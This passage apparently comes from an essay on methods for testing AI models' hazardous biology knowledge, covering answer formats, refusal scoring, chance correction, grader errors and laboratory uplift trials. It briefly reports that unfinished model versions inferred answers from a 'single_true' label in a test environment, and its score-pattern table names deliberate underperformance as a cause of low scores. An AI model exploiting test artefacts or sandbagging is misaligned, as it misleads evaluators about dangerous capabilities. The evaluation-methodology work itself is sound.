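| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% / 90.0% / 80% | 48.4% / 63.5% / 36.4% |

For laboratory skills, Astra scored far above the threshold on the multiple-choice test and below it on the written test. The difference in format could explain this, but the multiple-choice test covers virology and the written test covers errors in commonly published procedures. Astra may know more about virology, or the experts who set the two thresholds may have differed. In the second row, Astra passed the written test easily and passed the multiple-choice test only after the adjustment for refusals.

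The thresholds were also set in different ways. Three are roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, who did better than 80% of the experts tested. The 80% threshold for multiple-choice tacit knowledge is the score obtained by using the experts' most common answer to each question. OpenAI's 2025 card lists the 80th percentile on that test as 63%, which Astra would have just passed without any adjustment.

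The short-answer test of laboratory skills comes closest to a comparison of formats. OpenAI made it by rewriting 108 multiple-choice questions from a collection called ProtocolQA, and calls the result harder and more realistic, but publishes scores only for the rewritten version. Astra, one of the most capable models in existence, wrote an acceptable answer 41% of the time. Meta gave 82 ProtocolQA questions in multiple-choice form to CWM, a small coding model, which scored between 49% and 53%, depending on the instructions that came with them. CWM is unlikely to know more about laboratory procedures than Astra, since it scored 24% on a text-only version of the virology test and SecureBio measured Astra at 58%. The comparison is rough because the sets of ProtocolQA questions weren't identical, but it suggests that the change of format made them much harder.

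Neither company reports how one model did on the same biology questions in two answer formats. Meta did give models the same questions about scientific papers with and without a search tool, and the tool raised scores dramatically. Comparing answer formats in the same way would be no harder.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 also covers many kinds of task: knowledge questions, long virology tasks, attempts by experts to get dangerous help, and trials of whether the model helps people plan. MCNAIR, in a review of Anthropic's risk assessment for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a mix of automated and human-run tests and identifies RNA sequence design as the newest automated one. This variety protects against relying on one kind of task, but without items matched across formats, it can't show how format affected the results.

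### What to do with refusals

Astra's result on the 60-question multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge depends almost entirely on how testers treat refusals. The published percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and 6 wrong answers.

- If refusals count as wrong, the score is 38/60, or 63%.
- If the tester leaves them out, the score is 38/44, or 86%.
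- If they count as right, the score is 54/60, or 90%.

The threshold is 80%, so the first method clears the model and the other two flag it. OpenAI uses the third as a cautious upper limit, and SecureBio uses the second for its own tests of the same model. Neither gives the true score, because nobody knows how many of the 16 questions the model could have answered. Publishing all three counts lets readers apply whichever method they prefer.

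Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse is better still. Wallace and colleagues report that the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on the long-answer test because it refused to answer. A copy they trained to comply and to do better at biology beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. For the most sensitive tests of Astra, OpenAI also uses a version that doesn't refuse.

### Predicting laboratory results

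Some of those newer tests resemble attribute prediction. In one, OpenAI gave Astra laboratory measurements for about half of 411 small changes to a human protein and asked it to predict the rest. The measurements were unpublished, so Astra could not have memorised them. Astra scored 0.40 out of a possible 1, below the threshold of 0.60.

An older test, which OpenAI is now retiring, is closer to classification. The model sees five designed proteins and must say which bind to a target. Exactly one does, but the model isn't told this. Astra scored 0.0% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%. If a problem counts as solved only when the model names the right protein and no other, picking one at random would score 20%, so a score of zero suggests that something else went wrong. Astra may have named several proteins each time, or none. OpenAI found a different fault in the test. Some unfinished versions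 of the model had worked out the number of right answers from a label in the test environment containing "single_true".

The two tests use different proteins and different kinds of data, so they can't show whether Astra is better at predicting attributes than at classifying. Finding out would take a test designed to compare the two tasks.

### The same items in twelve versions

A *crossed design* tests each item under every combination of the features a tester wants to compare. A safety test battery could usefully vary the direction of the question (classification or attribute prediction), the form of the answer (yes or no, four options, or a short answer), and whether the model may write out its reasoning first. This gives twelve versions of each item (2 × 3 × 2). Testers can use the death cap, a poisonous mushroom described in common field guides, in place of more sensitive material.

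| | Yes or no | Four options | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | "A mushroom has a greenish cap, white gills and a cup at the base of its stem. Is it a death cap?" | The same description, then "Which of these four mushrooms is it?" | The same description, then "What is it?" |
| Attribute prediction | "Does a death cap have white gills?" | "Which of these four colours are a death cap's gills?" | "What colour are a death cap's gills?" |

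The model then answers each of these six questions twice, once immediately and once after reasoning in writing. Each question needs its own conversation because the wording of one could reveal the answer to another.

The questions in the table are also not fully matched, because the classification questions describe the gills, cap and stem, while the attribute questions ask only about the gills. A model could recognise a death cap by its cap and know nothing about its gills, just as Ruth sorted mushrooms without knowing about rings. The tester should therefore ask about each attribute separately and check whether removing it from the description makes the model worse at naming the mushroom.

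The correct answer to about half the yes-or-no questions should be no, and those questions should suggest something plausible, since a model can answer "Are a death cap's gills bright blue?" without knowing much. For multiple choice, the tester should replace any set of options from which a model can pick the right answer without seeing the question. The short-answer key has to include every correct answer.

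Every reply then counts as right, wrong, refused or unreadable. If a program can't find an answer in a reply, it should mark the reply unreadable, not wrong, and a person should look at a sample of the unreadable replies. If a second model extracts the answers, as one did for Meta, someone should also check that it doesn't turn vague replies into definite answers.

The versions without written reasoning are useful because models differ a lot in what they can do without it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured this for the GPT-6 Astra card. Without writing any reasoning, Astra solved about half of the mathematics problems that take a person 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved about half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. But if even part of the difference is real, testers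 can't assume that written reasoning will have the same size of effect in the next model.

Testers should also run at least one version twice. Otherwise, they could mistake score variation between identical runs for a format effect. Beger and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often failed puzzles it had passed earlier in the same format.

### A worked example with 200 items

Suppose a tester has 200 items on a hazardous subject and will treat a chance-corrected score of 45% or more as a cause for concern. To save time, she uses only three of the twelve versions. She asks the classification questions in two formats, yes-or-no and four-option multiple choice, and the attribute questions as short answers.

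| | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing | Chance-corrected score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, yes or no | 60% | 50% | 20% | 6.9 points |
| Classification, four options | 55% | 25% | 40% | 4.7 points |
| Attribute prediction, short answer | 48% | about 0% | 48% | 3.5 points |

The model's raw accuracy was highest on yes-or-no questions, but correcting the scores reverses the order of the formats. A tester who relied on classification would clear the model in either format, while one who relied on attribute prediction would flag it.

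The *standard error* measures how much a score would typically vary if the tester drew another 200 items from the same source. For accuracy p on n items with a guessing rate of c, the standard error of the corrected score is

√(p(1 − p) / n) / (1 − c)

The uncertainty in raw accuracy is about 3.5 points in all three rows. Correcting for chance stretches the scale, which multiplies the uncertainty by 2 for yes-or-no questions and by 1.33 for four-option questions. A yes-or-no test therefore needs almost four times as many items as a short-answer test to measure this model as precisely.

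The 48% score is 3 points above the 45% threshold, which is less than one standard error. The range within two standard errors of the score is 41% to 55%. If the model's true score were 45%, the tester would see 48% or more about one time in five. The tester would need about 1,100 items to distinguish 48% from 45% with reasonable confidence.

The difference between formats is much clearer than the difference from the threshold. The short-answer score is 28 points above the yes-or-no score, more than three times the uncertainty in that difference. But the two tests differ in both the direction of the question and the form of the answer. To separate these two effects, the tester would also need to test classification with short answers and attribute prediction with yes-or-no answers. The 8-point difference between the short-answer and four-option scores could easily be due to chance.

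Standard errors can also make a bad test look trustworthy, because they cover only the choice of items and not the possibility that yes-or-no questions fail to draw out what the model knows. For example, the yes-or-no result of 20% is more than three standard errors below 45%, so on that result alone, it seems almost impossible that the model is above 45%.

Even the four-option score isn't reassuring by itself. If all true scores seemed equally likely before the test, a result of 40% leaves about a 14% probability that the true score is above 45%. With the invented figures from the beginning, a 10% probability was enough to justify restricting a model. The comparison is loose, because a high score on 200 questions isn't the same as a dangerous capability, but it shows that a score below a threshold may still be too close to it.

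### Averages, best scores and items answered at least once

A battery with several formats needs a rule for combining their scores, and the tester should choose the rule before seeing the scores. In this example, three obvious rules give very different results.

The average of the three corrected scores is 36%, which is low enough to clear the model. Averaging makes the result more stable, but a format in which the model can't show what it knows lowers the average. Adding two more formats as unsuitable as the yes-or-no questions would bring the average below 30%, even though the model would know just as much. An average is useful for measuring how well a model typically performs, but it suits safety tests badly because someone who wants dangerous help will use whichever way of asking works.

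Taking the highest score across formats gives 48%, which flags the model. This rule fits the definition of a capability better than averaging does, but chance tends to inflate the highest of several uncertain scores. If a model does equally well in three formats, and the three scores are independent with a standard error of 5 points each, the highest is on average about 4 points above the true value.

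If a result in any one format is enough to flag a model, false alarms become much more common. Suppose a model's true corrected score is 40% in all three formats, so it should pass. The short-answer test alone would wrongly flag it about 7% of the time. If the errors in the three formats were independent, at least one format would flag it about 38% of the time. The actual rate would be lower, because errors tend to go in the same direction across formats when the items are matched, but it would still rise with every format added.

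Meta tested CWM with six options for its instructions, including no instructions, and chose to give none because that seemed to work best. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens, scores ranged from 28.9% to 34.0% across the six options. The margin of error was about 8 points, so much of that range may be due to chance.

A tester can avoid most of this bias by using half of the items to find the best format and the other half to measure the score in that format. But this leaves only 100 items for the measurement, which raises the standard error of a short-answer score near 48% to 5 points. Writing new items for the second stage would avoid this increase.

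The third rule counts an item as known if the model gets it right in any format. It hardly works, although it sounds like the most cautious choice, because guessing alone can push a model over the 45% threshold. A model that guesses on both the yes-or-no and the four-option version of an item gets both wrong with probability 0.50 × 0.75, or 37.5%, so the other 62.5% of items count as known. With all twelve versions, eight of them open to guessing, a model that knew nothing would be credited with about 98% of the items. In the example, the yes-or-no questions alone would give at least 60% under this rule, but random guessing on them would give about 50%, also above the threshold.

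The tester could correct for this by treating 62.5% as the new guessing rate, but only if the guesses were independent. It would be simpler to count only short answers, or to require a right answer in two different formats.

Similar rules do make sense for some tasks. In its hacking tests, Meta counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, because real attackers can also keep trying. An attacker can see when a break-in has worked, but someone who gets four different answers to a biology question usually can't tell which is right, so counting the best one overstates how useful the model would be. Wallace and colleagues tried a method such a person could use, asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer, but it didn't improve scores on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge.

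For the invented model, a sensible report would give all three scores and call the result undecided. The model would clearly pass only if its score in its best format were well below the threshold on new items, and clearly fail only if that score were well above it. Missing a dangerous capability would do more harm than a false alarm, which is a reason to keep the safeguards on until the result is clear.

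### From score patterns to further tests

Most patterns of scores across the twelve versions have more than one possible cause, so the last column of the table gives a follow-up test that could tell the causes apart.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute prediction high and classification low, whatever the form of the answer | The model can use the category's name to recall its attributes but can't go the other way, or the descriptions are too vague | Give the model a list of names to check one by one, and have experts name the items from the same descriptions |
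| Classification high, attribute prediction low | The model knows only what separates the categories | Ask separately about attributes that the categories share |
| Multiple choice high, short answers low | The model recognises answers that it can't recall, the options contain clues, or the marking is too strict | Show the options without the question, and have a person mark the short answers again |
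| Short answers high, multiple choice low | Wrong options mislead the model, or the program misreads its choice | Read the replies and write new wrong options |
| High only with written reasoning | The question takes several steps | Ask about each step separately |
| Lower with written reasoning | The reply runs out of space, or the model reasons its way to a wrong answer | Allow longer replies and count the unfinished ones |
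| Many refusals, mostly in short answers | Safety training | Use a version that doesn't refuse |
| Far below guessing | A fault in the scoring, or deliberate underperformance | Read the raw replies |
| Low in every version | Missing knowledge, suppressed knowledge, or deliberate underperformance | Train a copy on similar items and test it on the rest |

The last row is the hardest to interpret, because suppressed knowledge can stay hidden in every format until further training brings it back, as O'Brien and colleagues found. Before clearing a model because of low scores, a tester should therefore at least try training it further, especially if its weights will be public.

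High scores in every version are strong evidence that the model has the knowledge, but not that it can use it to carry out a long project. Carro and colleagues treat the number of steps in a task and the number of exchanges with the user as features of a test that are separate from the form of the answer. All twelve versions ask a single question and take a single reply, so neither number varies.

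### Costs, graders and false alarms

Twelve versions of 200 items make 2,400 questions, which cost little to run on a model that answers in seconds. Expert time is the greater expense. Someone has to write plausible wrong options, check that the versions match, and measure how well people do on each. OpenAI paid 19 scientists to take its short-answer version of ProtocolQA and 12 to take its written troubleshooting test. A model starts each conversation afresh, but experts would remember the questions, so different experts would have to take different versions. A fair comparison would therefore need many more of them.

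A tester on a small budget could give each item in only three or four versions and rotate the versions so that each gets an equal share of the items. This would still reveal large format effects. She could also start with the two least similar versions and add others only if the scores on those two differ.

Grading errors are a more serious objection, because short answers have to be graded, usually by another model. In the worked example, a grader that accepts one wrong answer in eighteen and makes no other mistakes would raise a model's score from a true 45% to 48%, which is enough to change the result. A grader that is too strict would place a model below the threshold when its true score is above it. OpenAI compared its automatic grader for long answers with a biosecurity expert and adjusted the rubric where the two disagreed. Carro and colleagues add that the grader should not come from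 the same family as the model it grades, since models tend to give higher scores to answers like their own.

A tester can still correct for a known error rate. If a check of 200 wrong answers shows that the grader accepts 5% of them, the tester can use 5% as the guessing rate in the usual formula. The example's 48% would then become (0.48 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 45%, which is exactly at the threshold. Multiple choice avoids these grading errors but brings back guessing and clues in the options.

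More formats will also produce more false alarms, even when testers check each alarm with a second set of items. If an alarm only leads to further testing, a few extra alarms add some days of work. But if a flagged model stays unreleased for months, developers will have a strong reason to drop the format that keeps raising alarms. They should therefore decide in advance which formats count and what happens when a model scores high in one of them.

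### Whether laboratory work should replace questions

Another objection is that this effort goes into the wrong kind of test. People who worry about biological weapons want to know whether a model would help someone make one, and perhaps the best way to find out is to watch people do harmless laboratory work with a model's help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports such a trial. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or the internet alone on laboratory tasks that stand in for steps in producing a virus. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most of all in growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with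 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant.

This trial is very different from a multiple-choice test, and models that did well on biology questions helped novices less than might be expected from their scores. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a useful amount of help. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and more than a doubling. The models also date from mid-2025, and those available now are considerably stronger.

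A trial like this measures what a novice and a model achieve together. The novice has to think of the right question, understand the answer, decide whether to believe it and then do the work by hand. If the experiment fails, the model may have lacked the knowledge, or the novice may never have asked for it. The result is therefore a poor measure of what the model knows, but a better guide than any quiz to what this group of people could do with the model.

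OpenAI uses both kinds of evidence. As a precaution, it treats Astra as highly capable in biology, mainly because of Astra's scores on questions, and says that further laboratory trials might change that conclusion. Starting with questions makes sense because a crossed set takes days to run, while a laboratory trial takes months, during which newer models come out.

The two methods would be more useful if researchers combined them. They could collect the questions novices asked during a trial, note where their work went wrong, and test the same model on the missing facts in several formats. If the model could supply a fact when asked directly, the novice had failed to elicit it, and a more skilled user might succeed. If it could not supply the fact in any format, even after training to stop refusals, the model itself was probably the obstacle.
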